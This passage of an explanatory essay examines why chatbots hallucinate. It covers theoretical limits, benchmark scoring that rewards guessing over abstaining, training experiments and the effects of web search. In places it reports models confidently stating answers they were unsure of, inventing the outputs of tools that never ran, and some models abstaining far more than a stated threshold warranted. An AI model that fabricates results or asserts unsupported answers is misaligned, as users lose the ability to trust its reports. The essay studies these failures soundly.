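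The amount of data required is impractical, however. With an alphabet of only 27 symbols, their formula requires more than 10³⁷ examples to cover questions of up to 25 characters, the length of "What does PGGB stand for?" They prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth without assumptions about how language works, and stress that they aren't estimating what real models need. The reply shows that diagonalization sets no minimum on how often a model errs. If a chatbot hallucinates often, the cause must be its data or its algorithm, but the proof doesn't show how to improve either in practice.

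### The open-world argument

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, agrees with Suzuki and colleagues about cases where users' questions resemble the training data, but argues that this resemblance isn't guaranteed in the real world. Intelligent systems face an open-ended future and tasks that nobody specified in advance, and finite experience can't settle every new case.

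One argument, that past cases can't guarantee future ones, goes back to David Hume. Bowen Xu illustrates it with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed every day and concludes that it always will be, until the farmer kills it. The "no free lunch" theorem supports the argument mathematically. It implies that no way of learning is better than another without some assumption about the problems ahead. If the training examples are points on a graph, many curves pass through all of them but differ elsewhere, and the points alone can't show which curve is right.

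Bowen Xu distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. False memorization contradicts something in the training data, and a developer can in principle correct it, because that data is finite. False generalization extends a pattern to a new case where it doesn't hold, and Bowen Xu considers this kind inevitable.

The conclusion that no language model can be guaranteed to avoid error is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong. The turkey's prediction that it would be fed was correct every day of its life but one. People also generalize from limited experience, and many of their predictions are reliable enough to act on.

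Bowen Xu objects that a model would be useless if it tried to avoid error by declining every question that went beyond its experience. A system that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to work out 1 × 2, even if it has never encountered that problem.

That is a good objection for arithmetic but not for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where a model that hasn't learned the date loses nothing by declining to answer. But the model still has to judge which kind of question each new one is. Bowen Xu similarly argues that a second model trained to catch the first one's errors will also get questions unlike those it was trained on. The risk for someone asking a factual question is greatest when a familiar pattern seems to fit the question but the true answer is an exception.

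### Breadth and validity

A model could also avoid false statements by keeping to a narrow range of safe ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study this as a game. An opponent secretly picks a "language" (an infinite set of valid strings) from a known list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the player must produce a valid string that the opponent hasn't yet revealed. Nobody tells the player whether an answer was valid. If the valid strings are true statements, an invalid string is a hallucination.

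In a simplified version of one of their examples, the hidden set contains either all the integers or all those from some starting point upward. The opponent has so far revealed every integer from −3 to 100. The player can safely say 101, 102 and so on, because these numbers belong to every candidate set that fits. But −4 is a wrong answer if the set starts at −3.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, for any list of candidate languages, some strategy eventually stops making errors. This is surprising, because Mark Gold proved in 1967 that a player often can't work out which language the opponent picked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's strategy avoids errors by switching to ever narrower candidates as examples arrive, so it may end up covering only a small part of the language.

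They left open whether a player could have both validity and breadth. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that this is impossible for most interesting lists of candidates, if breadth means being able to produce every valid string not yet revealed. The main idea is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a generator eventually could produce all the remaining valid strings and nothing else.
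2. Its possible outputs, together with the strings already revealed, would then be exactly the hidden language.
3. The player could compare that set with each candidate and so identify the language.
4. For these lists, identifying the language is impossible, so no such generator exists.

The third step requires a way to check whether the generator could produce a given string. Such a check always exists for a program that writes one token at a time, so the theorem covers chatbots. Charikar and Pabbaraju independently reached a similar result in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) found the same conflict under every formal definition of breadth in the two earlier papers.

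The ability to produce every valid string is a very high standard, though. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) requires only a positive fraction of the language and finds that a generator can then be both valid and reasonably broad. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) finds that one strategy can always guarantee half. No strategy can guarantee more in general, because the opponent can use up about half of the strings by revealing them first.

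A strategy with good overall coverage can still leave large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei show that, for some lists of candidates, the opponent can force any strategy that eventually stops making errors to leave arbitrarily large regions of the language almost empty. They compare this to a model that covers most things well but neglects certain topics. An obscure subject could easily fall into such a gap, but the user would then get "I don't know" or an omission rather than a false answer.

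The impossibility also depends on the player seeing only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if the opponent also provides invalid strings, labeled as such, the player can achieve both validity and full breadth for any list of candidates. They suggest that post-training feedback could therefore be crucial, because it marks some answers as wrong.

### Limited memory

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) challenges a solution that the arguments so far allow, in which a model avoids false answers by declining whenever it is unsure. To decline at the right times, a model must distinguish the facts it has learned from countless plausible statements it hasn't learned, and this takes memory.

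Computer scientists have long studied the same problem in approximate membership filters. The best known is the Bloom filter, introduced in 1970. A filter is a compact summary of a list. A browser, for example, could use one to check web addresses against a list of dangerous sites without storing every address in full. The filter accepts everything on the list, but it also wrongly accepts a small share, ε, of everything else.

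The smallest possible filter follows from a counting argument. Suppose there are *n* facts among a far larger number of plausible statements.

1. In any one state of its memory, the filter accepts about a share ε of all the statements.
2. That state can represent a set of *n* facts only if the filter accepts all of them. For a randomly chosen set, the chance of this is about εⁿ.
3. To be able to represent every possible set, the filter therefore needs at least about (1/ε)ⁿ different states.
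4. Distinguishing that many states takes *n* log₂(1/ε) bits, or log₂(1/ε) bits per fact.

| Share of non-facts wrongly accepted | Minimum memory per fact |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 25% | 2 bits |
| 1% | 6.6 bits |
| 0.1% | 10 bits |
| One in a million | 20 bits |

Each additional bit per fact halves the share of non-facts that the filter accepts. Even a low share can cause many errors, because most questions have many possible wrong answers. Suppose a filter checked all 365 possible birthdays of someone it had no information about. With an error rate of 1% per date, it would accept at least one date about 97% of the time. This would fall to about 31% with an error rate of 0.1%, and to about 0.04% with an error rate of one in a million.

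Guo and Li's theorem covers more than filters. Their model can give each statement any confidence from 0 to 1, and it may forget some of the facts. The penalty for giving a statement confidence *x* is −ln *x* if it is a fact and −ln(1 − *x*) if it isn't, much like the loss in pretraining. The memory needed per fact depends on how different the model's confidence in facts is from its confidence in non-facts. If *P* is the distribution of confidence scores for facts and *Q* the distribution for non-facts, the minimum is

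Σ *P*(*x*) log₂(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)) bits per fact,

adding up over the possible scores. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Guo and Li prove that when memory is short, the best model gives every fact the same high confidence, gives a share *q* of the non-facts exactly that confidence too, and gives all the other non-facts zero. This uses the memory better than leaving out some facts or giving everything an intermediate confidence. It requires log₂(1/*q*) bits per fact, as in the filter.

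Suppose a model gave some non-facts a confidence of 30% but never gave a fact that score. Every statement with that score would be false, so the model could reduce its penalty by giving those statements zero instead. The only non-facts that should get any confidence are those the model can't distinguish from facts, and it must treat those as it treats facts.

A chatbot that abstains whenever its confidence is below some threshold therefore can't assert the facts without also asserting some non-facts. If the facts and some non-facts all have a confidence of 90%, a chatbot with a threshold of 80% asserts them all, and one with a threshold of 95% asserts nothing.

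Unlike the singleton-rate bound, the result does not depend on missing training data. Guo and Li assume that the model has trained on correct data and count every statement outside its set of known facts as false. Even false memorization, which Bowen Xu considers correctable in principle, would therefore persist in a model without enough memory.

The theorem also assumes that the facts are random and make up a vanishingly small share of all plausible statements. Under these assumptions, any model with finite memory wrongly accepts some non-facts unless it rejects everything. Forgetting some facts reduces the memory required only a little. For a model that simply accepts or rejects statements and wrongly accepts 1% of non-facts, forgetting a tenth of the facts reduces the minimum memory from 6.6 bits per fact to 5.5.

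Guo and Li tested the prediction by training very small models (about 9,000 to 33,000 parameters) to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, the models gave some other strings the same high confidence as the target strings. The results fit the theory less neatly for the model with one parameter per string, whose confidence scores became more spread out when training put little weight on recognizing the target strings. Increasing that weight improved recall but sharply increased wrong acceptances. Guo and Li therefore recommend emphasizing the rejection of false statements during training.

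They also trained a small set of added weights in Qwen3.5-2B, a model of about 2 billion parameters, to recognize 10,000 invented ID numbers or real ISBNs (book identification numbers). The differences between its confidence in facts and non-facts corresponded to 14–22% more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. Pretraining helped the model learn faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off between memory and errors.

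It is less clear that memory is this scarce in a large chatbot. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of roughly 2 bits per parameter under favorable conditions. At that rate, 100 billion parameters could hold 20 bits about each of 10 billion facts, enough for a model to accept only about one in a million false statements as true. Guo and Li reply that models devote only a small part of their capacity to arbitrary facts, because training methods discourage pure memorization and grammar and reasoning compete for the same space. In Qwen, the added weights stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits each, but this is weak evidence about what full pretraining could store, because such weights can make only limited changes to a model.

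The best use of memory also depends on how errors are penalized. In the experiment with random letters, recording exactly which strings are real takes about 58 bits per string. A model with only 2 bits per string could store about 3% of them exactly, reject everything else and never accept a false one. Guo and Li's penalty rules this out because it is infinite for a fact given zero confidence. Their limit also rules it out, because exact storage takes more and more memory as the number of plausible statements grows. But a developer who minded false answers much more than missing ones might prefer such a model.

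The theorem is a serious objection to the idea that abstaining has no downside. To give fewer false answers, a chatbot must have more memory or forget more facts, and adjusting the threshold doesn't change that. The theorem doesn't show that false answers must be common, because it doesn't specify how much memory a real chatbot has available. It also applies differently to a chatbot that can look facts up, because those facts don't have to fit in its weights.

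### A program that never hallucinates

Suzuki and colleagues count any computer program that turns one text into another as a language model. The OpenAI preprint describes a program that answers from a calculator and a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This program is a language model under that definition, so it disproves the literal claim that every language model must hallucinate.

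The program escapes each argument in a different way. In Xu and colleagues' formal world, every "I don't know" would count as a wrong answer, because each question has only one correct reply. Bowen Xu also objects to that assumption and doesn't think such a reply should simply count as wrong. The program avoids false generalization by not generalizing, except in arithmetic, and it avoids the conflict between breadth and validity by giving up breadth. As for memory, it stores every entry in full. This is practical in an ordinary database, where a billion entries of 200 bytes each would take up 200 gigabytes, less than many laptops can hold.

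The program can answer only questions that somebody has entered, worded as they were entered. If the database contains "What does PGGB stand for?", a user who asks "What is PGGB short for?" gets "I don't know". The entries must also stay true, so an entry about the current holder of an office would need a date or regular updates.

Accepting rewordings would make the program much more useful, but it would then have to determine whether two questions mean the same thing. A user who asks who wrote *Choke* might mean Stuart Woods's novel or Chuck Palahniuk's, and a program that matched the question to the wrong entry would give a false answer even if its database were accurate. The counterexample therefore doesn't show that a program could answer the range of questions people ask chatbots without error.

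Chatbots already differ in how they balance answering against abstaining, as Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 do on AA-Omniscience. Developers may be able to reduce wrong answers and abstentions at the same time, but none of these theorems quantifies by how much.

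## Why trained chatbots guess instead of saying "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a chatbot to abstain whenever it lacks an answer, and some chatbots now abstain fairly often. Kalai and colleagues think many keep guessing because developers compare models mainly on tests that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. On such a test, a model that guesses will usually outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains.

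### What a guess is worth

Suppose a model's answer has a 30% chance of being correct. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, and saying "I don't know" still earns 0.

More generally, let *p* be the probability that the answer is right and *L* the penalty for an error. A guess then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is above zero when *p*(1 + *L*) is greater than *L*, so guessing pays only if

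*p* > *t*, where *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Penalty for an error (*L*) | Threshold (*t*) | Average score for a guess, 30% sure | Average score for a guess, 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) used a much harsher penalty in one set of prompts, where a wrong answer lost 100 points. That puts the confidence threshold for answering at about 99%.

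Kalai and colleagues prove that if a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing has a better expected score than saying "I don't know". Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, at least one specific answer has some chance of being correct. OpenAI points out that even random guesses at birthdays are occasionally right, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses will look slightly better than one that says "I don't know".

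A test can create the same incentive by giving credit for abstentions instead of penalizing errors. If an abstention earns 0.75 points and an error earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, just as it should with a penalty of 3. If *t* is the credit for abstaining, subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* converts this system into the one with penalties. Kalai and colleagues gave credit for abstaining in their experiments because they found it simpler to explain.

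### What the popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four influential leaderboards, mostly as they stood in mid-2025, to see how common this incentive is. The tests included multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics, software repairs and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten gave essentially no credit for "I don't know".

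The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' messages on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An invented answer could therefore still score higher than an admission of ignorance.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but that doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would have perfect calibration if it got every question wrong and stated 0% confidence each time.

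These tests can affect a model even if they aren't used to train it. Developers use test scores to choose training data, model designs and training methods, and they are less likely to adopt a technique that lowers a headline score. OpenAI argues that adding a few tests of hallucination won't help much while hundreds of others penalize abstaining.

The survey shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly it affects chatbots' answers to factual questions. Most of the ten tests measure reasoning, coding or following instructions. A model that attempts every coding problem doesn't necessarily make up people's birthdays. A failed attempt at coding also often does little harm, because the programmer can test the code.

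Kalai and colleagues made a more relevant comparison using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They gave the questions to two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, once without mentioning the scoring and once with an instruction to always give a best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
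| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 78% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini gave more correct answers than GPT-5-mini, but also nearly four times as many wrong ones. A penalty of a tenth of a point per error would have put GPT-5-mini ahead. Earlier figures that OpenAI took from its GPT-5 system card show the same pattern. There, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the thinking version of GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong.

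When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about an additional 62% of the test's questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 6 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had chosen to give. GPT-5-mini was evidently fairly good at choosing which questions to skip.

OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA. A developer that wants a model to say "I don't know" more often can accept a slightly worse score on some tests, so the incentive to guess can't be overwhelming.

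### Stating the scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues propose using an "open rubric", which means telling the model how a test will score errors and abstentions. The model could then guess when the scoring favors guessing and abstain when it doesn't. Tests usually have a closed rubric, where the model gets only the question.

They tested the idea in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They wanted to know whether the two kinds of test would favor or discourage a simple method of reducing hallucinations:

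1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model receives both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the program returns the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

For comparison, the researchers averaged the scores of the same two answers without the consistency check. Each cell in the table gives the score without the check, then the score with it. A score of 1 would mean every answer was correct.

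| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

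A developer might reject the check because of the results in the first column. The check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, even though it also cut the error rate from about 28% to 9%. When the question stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1, the check raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. It also improved all four models' scores when the stated penalty was 0, 3 or 9.

When the penalty was 0, the small gains in accuracy came from giving the models a second attempt, not from abstaining. The instructions in this case told the models never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with one in which each model picked the better of its two answers.

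The check raised every score even when the models didn't know about the penalty of 1. Stating the rule also helped, because the models could adjust to it. GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the rule was stated.

All four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the check, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so it would have done better by abstaining on every question.

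The experiment compared ways of using existing models and didn't train any. It shows that a different scoring rule would make one safeguard look better, but it doesn't show that changing the leaderboards would lead developers to build more cautious chatbots. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced newer models, so the scores are out of date.

### Following the rule or following the wording

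A model that abstains more often under a stated rule may be responding to the mention of abstaining rather than to the penalty for an error. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), using short trivia questions and Kalai and colleagues' wording.

With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained from 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", the abstention rate rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% hardly changed the rate with that line and lowered it by 5.5 percentage points without it.

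The models might have been unable to estimate how likely they were to be right, so Moon showed them a proposed answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The threshold still had little effect. Two larger models, with 14 billion parameters, did apply the threshold in this test, but it hardly affected how often they abstained when answering questions themselves.

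*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed and let them abstain. Under the stated scoring, a correct answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost between half a point and 2 points. According to Moon's summary, an instruction to abstain affected the models more than the size of the penalty did.

These results are a good reason not to treat a high abstention rate as proof that a model is weighing risks, but they don't show that the leading chatbots have the same weakness. The four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment were much more capable, and they did abstain more at higher thresholds.

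### How later training adds errors and removes them

Some post-training teaches guessing without using a test. If an example dialogue states a fact that the model never learned, the model can match the example only by stating something it has no basis for. Gekhman and colleagues studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by varying the share of unfamiliar facts in the training examples. The model learned those facts slowly, and became more likely to hallucinate as it learned them. The model is now several generations old, but the experiment suggests that developers should be careful about training a chatbot to recite facts it didn't learn in pretraining.

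Preference tuning can also make models more overconfident. In Moon's study, it made all four families of models more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, by an average of 9 percentage points, while their accuracy hardly changed. But their scores under Kalai and colleagues' stated rule also improved, so greater overconfidence on one kind of question doesn't always mean worse decisions about when to answer.

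Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can give models an incentive to guess. *KARL* (2026) reports that the standard version tends to make models more confident and less likely to abstain. *TIAR* (2026) describes earlier work in which rewarding only correct answers encouraged guessing, while scoring correct answers, errors and abstentions separately reduced hallucinations.

In an early phase of their research, Terven and colleagues trained some copies of three open models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and other copies with a penalty for errors. On new questions scored with a penalty, the copies trained with the penalty did better in all six combinations of model and question set. This is more direct evidence for the incentive account than the survey of leaderboards, because the researchers changed the reward and observed the result. But the copies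 trained with the penalty scored higher than a model that always abstained would have in only one of the six combinations.

Part of the difficulty comes from how reinforcement learning uses the reward. In Terven and colleagues' main experiment, a correct answer earned 1 − *τ*, an error −*τ* and an abstention 0, where *τ* was the confidence threshold in the prompt. (In this formula *τ* has nothing to do with temperature.) For each question, the model generated several replies, and training favored those that earned more than the average of the others. The results for a group of eight replies show how this can go wrong:

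- If all eight replies are answers and two are correct, each correct one earns 6/7 of a point more than the average of the others, whatever the threshold. The threshold lowers every reward equally, so it has no effect on what the model learns.
- If one reply is an abstention and two of the seven answers are correct, the abstention earns *τ* − 2/7 more than the average of the others. Training then favors abstaining if the threshold is above 29%.
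- If all eight replies are abstentions, they all earn 0 and the comparison favors none of them.

A model that never abstains can't learn to do so from a penalty, and one that always abstains can get stuck doing so. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies this kind of failure and proposes a fix.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. Higher rewards made the models abstain more often.

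A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate component to decide which answers to show. Terven and colleagues built such a selector from a second copy of the answering model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. They generated four answers to each of 2,000 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA, labeled each answer right or wrong, and trained the copy to predict the labels. They compared the selector with a filter that asked the original model whether its answer was true and adjusted the resulting probability. The table gives averages for thresholds of 65% and 85% on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions.

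| Method | Share of questions answered | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79% | 43% |
| Four versions of reinforcement learning | 28–46% | 22–31% |
| Filter using the model's own judgment | 20% | 23% |
| Trained selector | 31% | 15% |

The selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors on those it answered. Reinforcement learning also made the model much more cautious, but the differences between the four versions varied too much from run to run to show which was best.

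The selector did worse on NQ-Open, a different set of questions. It answered about 10% of them, and 43% of those answers were wrong, so always abstaining would have scored better. Strict grading exaggerates the errors somewhat. When a reviewer checked a sample of 150 replies with help from ChatGPT, 40 that the automatic grader had marked wrong were right. After these corrections, the selector's overall score on NQ-Open was still just below zero.

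Moon found that a learned habit of abstaining can also be fragile. One trained model answered only 1% of questions at a threshold of 75%. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model answered more than 93%.

### What developers report

Developers usually publish a system card with a major new model that describes how they tested it. The cards from 2026 suggest that newer models don't always decline to answer more often than the ones they replace.

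Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the model was more accurate than Opus 4.8 but hallucinated slightly more. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, hallucinated much less than Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, described a similar trade-off. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. The similar net scores imply that roughly half of the additional answers were wrong.

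Anthropic's models have also become better at admitting when they lack a tool they need. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, reports that when prompts required a missing tool, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing something in only 26% of cases, compared with 85% for Claude Mythos Preview. Earlier models had often made up the output of a program that never ran. It is presumably easier for a model to recognize that it lacks a tool than that it never learned a particular date.

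The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists one test, which uses cases flagged by users. These cases are closer to ordinary use than SimpleQA's questions are, but users can flag only the errors they notice. According to Kalai and colleagues, Google's launch announcement for Gemini 3 gave accuracy as its headline SimpleQA result.

### Limits of changing the scoring

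Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are more realistic, because people rarely tell a chatbot how much an error would harm them. They defend open rubrics by comparing chatbots to students, who guess more in exams than in everyday life because they know when they are taking an exam and how it will be marked. The researchers argue that current chatbots always behave as if they were taking an exam.

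Kalai and colleagues also suggest tests in which the model must judge how serious an error would be. A wrong expansion of an abbreviation usually does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but don't specify how much worse each is than the one before. A model that follows stated confidence thresholds well might still choose a poor one when the user doesn't supply any.

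A chatbot can also abstain too much. Moon cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained from 47% of questions when the instructions set a threshold of only 10%. When a model abstains, a user who would have accepted an uncertain lead gets nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose testing each model at several penalties for wrong answers, including zero, where a model that always abstains earns nothing. But at the higher penalties in their experiment, a model that always abstains would have outscored all four leading models in their ordinary form.

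A more basic objection is that a new scoring rule doesn't supply the facts a model lacks or make it better at detecting which facts it lacks. OpenAI agrees that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but argues that recognizing a gap in knowledge can be easier than answering correctly. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

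That example involves ignorance of a whole subject. Detecting ignorance of a single obscure detail about a familiar subject is harder, and the signals of ignorance that researchers have found inside models are less reliable for such details. GPT-5-mini skipped most SimpleQA questions and chose well which ones to skip, but more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong.

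## What searching the web changes

GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek apparently answered the PGGB question without searching the web. A search for the abbreviation would probably have found the software's own page, and the chatbots could have copied the name from it.

Searching the web can supply a fact that the model never stored, one it stored but can't recall, or one that changed after its training data ended. It also gets around the reversal curse, because a model can use a fact on a web page in either direction.

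Search seems to help most with short questions that have one clear answer. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 got 49% of SimpleQA's questions right from memory. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5's thinking version got 95.1% right with web search. The settings may have differed in other ways, but search probably accounts for most of the gap. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty, which would leave hardly any room for improvement.

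Search also seems to help on Google's FACTS Leaderboard, a broader set of factual tests. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-generated summary of the research, reports that the best models got facts wrong about a third of the time and that search tools improved their accuracy. The one-third figure is a general error rate, not the rate that remains after searching. To measure the effect of search, researchers need to give the same model the same questions with and without it, as Fan and colleagues did.

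### From question to citation

A chatbot that searches goes through roughly six steps, and each can introduce an error.

1. The model generates either an answer or a search request. If it answers a question from memory when it should have searched, it can make any of the errors that models make from memory.
2. The model writes a query, which may leave out something essential. Which?, a British consumer organization, asked chatbots about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini described a rule that wouldn't have applied to a British customer, and ChatGPT cited American websites for it.
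3. A search engine returns a list of pages, and the software or the model selects some of them. These may be out of date. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave Which? rates of capital gains tax that hadn't applied since October 2024.
4. The software fetches the selected pages and adds their text to the model's input. If a page doesn't open, the model may have only a short extract from the search results.
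5. The model writes the answer one token at a time, using both the retrieved text and its weights, which may conflict. After the election of Pope Leo, several chatbots still named Francis as pope, according to Status-Q's *Fake (AI) News*, a blog post about a study of news answers. Copilot did so in a reply that also mentioned Francis's death.
6. The model attaches citations. It generates these too, and a link to a real page doesn't guarantee that the page supports the sentence beside it.

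Many chatbots can search again if the first results are poor, but this helps only if something in the results shows that they are poor.

### Finding the right page

To find out which of these steps causes most errors, researchers at Stanford University put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 (Stanford HAI, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, 2026). The questions were about details in that day's articles from BBC News services for six regions. No model could have learned the day's news in training, so high scores had to come mainly from search. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% of its answers correct, and Grok 4 got 95.0%.

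About 12% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had three language models sort these 1,497 errors by cause. In 39%, the chatbot hadn't found a relevant enough page. In another 33%, it had answered from a page on the same subject with different facts. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always extracted the right answer.

One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but a chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. The chatbot didn't invent the answer, and the site may have had grounds for its figure. But a user would have no reason to suspect that the answer didn't come from the BBC article.

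*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that such substitutions were especially common in Hindi. The chatbots averaged 79% accuracy on the Hindi questions and 89–91% on those for each of the other five regions, and their Hindi answers cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The paper attributes part of the accuracy gap to the Hindi service's greater coverage of local news and other difficult topics, but Hindi answers were less accurate even within the same topic. The researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have made English sources more likely to appear.

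A user's mistake can also end up in the query. The researchers added one small falsehood, such as a misattributed quotation, to each of some questions about the United States and Canada. Four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%. Gemini 3 Pro often noticed the falsehood without answering correctly, pointing out 80% of the falsehoods but getting just 55% of the questions right.

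The multiple-choice format probably makes the chatbots seem more accurate than they would be in ordinary use. When the researchers removed the options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

### Checking citations against their sources

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to test longer answers, in which a chatbot makes many claims and cites a source for each. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. After each of the chatbot's first two answers, another language model writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns.

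To grade the answers, a program extracts individual claims, searches for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist, if the citation doesn't match the source, or if the source doesn't fully support what the model wrote. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the statement that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

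Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader instead looks for software packages and functions that don't exist, and fails the whole answer if it finds one. To save money, Fan and colleagues graded only 500 of the 950 conversations, including all 200 on programming. The table gives the percentage of answers that failed for programming and the percentage of claims that failed for everything else.

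| Model | Web search | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | No | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Yes | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and lowered GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. Both models improved greatly in research and medicine, but with search GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in programming.

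A true claim fails if the model cites the wrong source for it or a source that only partly supports it, so these percentages don't mean that 30% or 38% of what the models wrote was false. The automated grader also makes mistakes. On a sample of more than 120 research claims, it agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, while the two reviewers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

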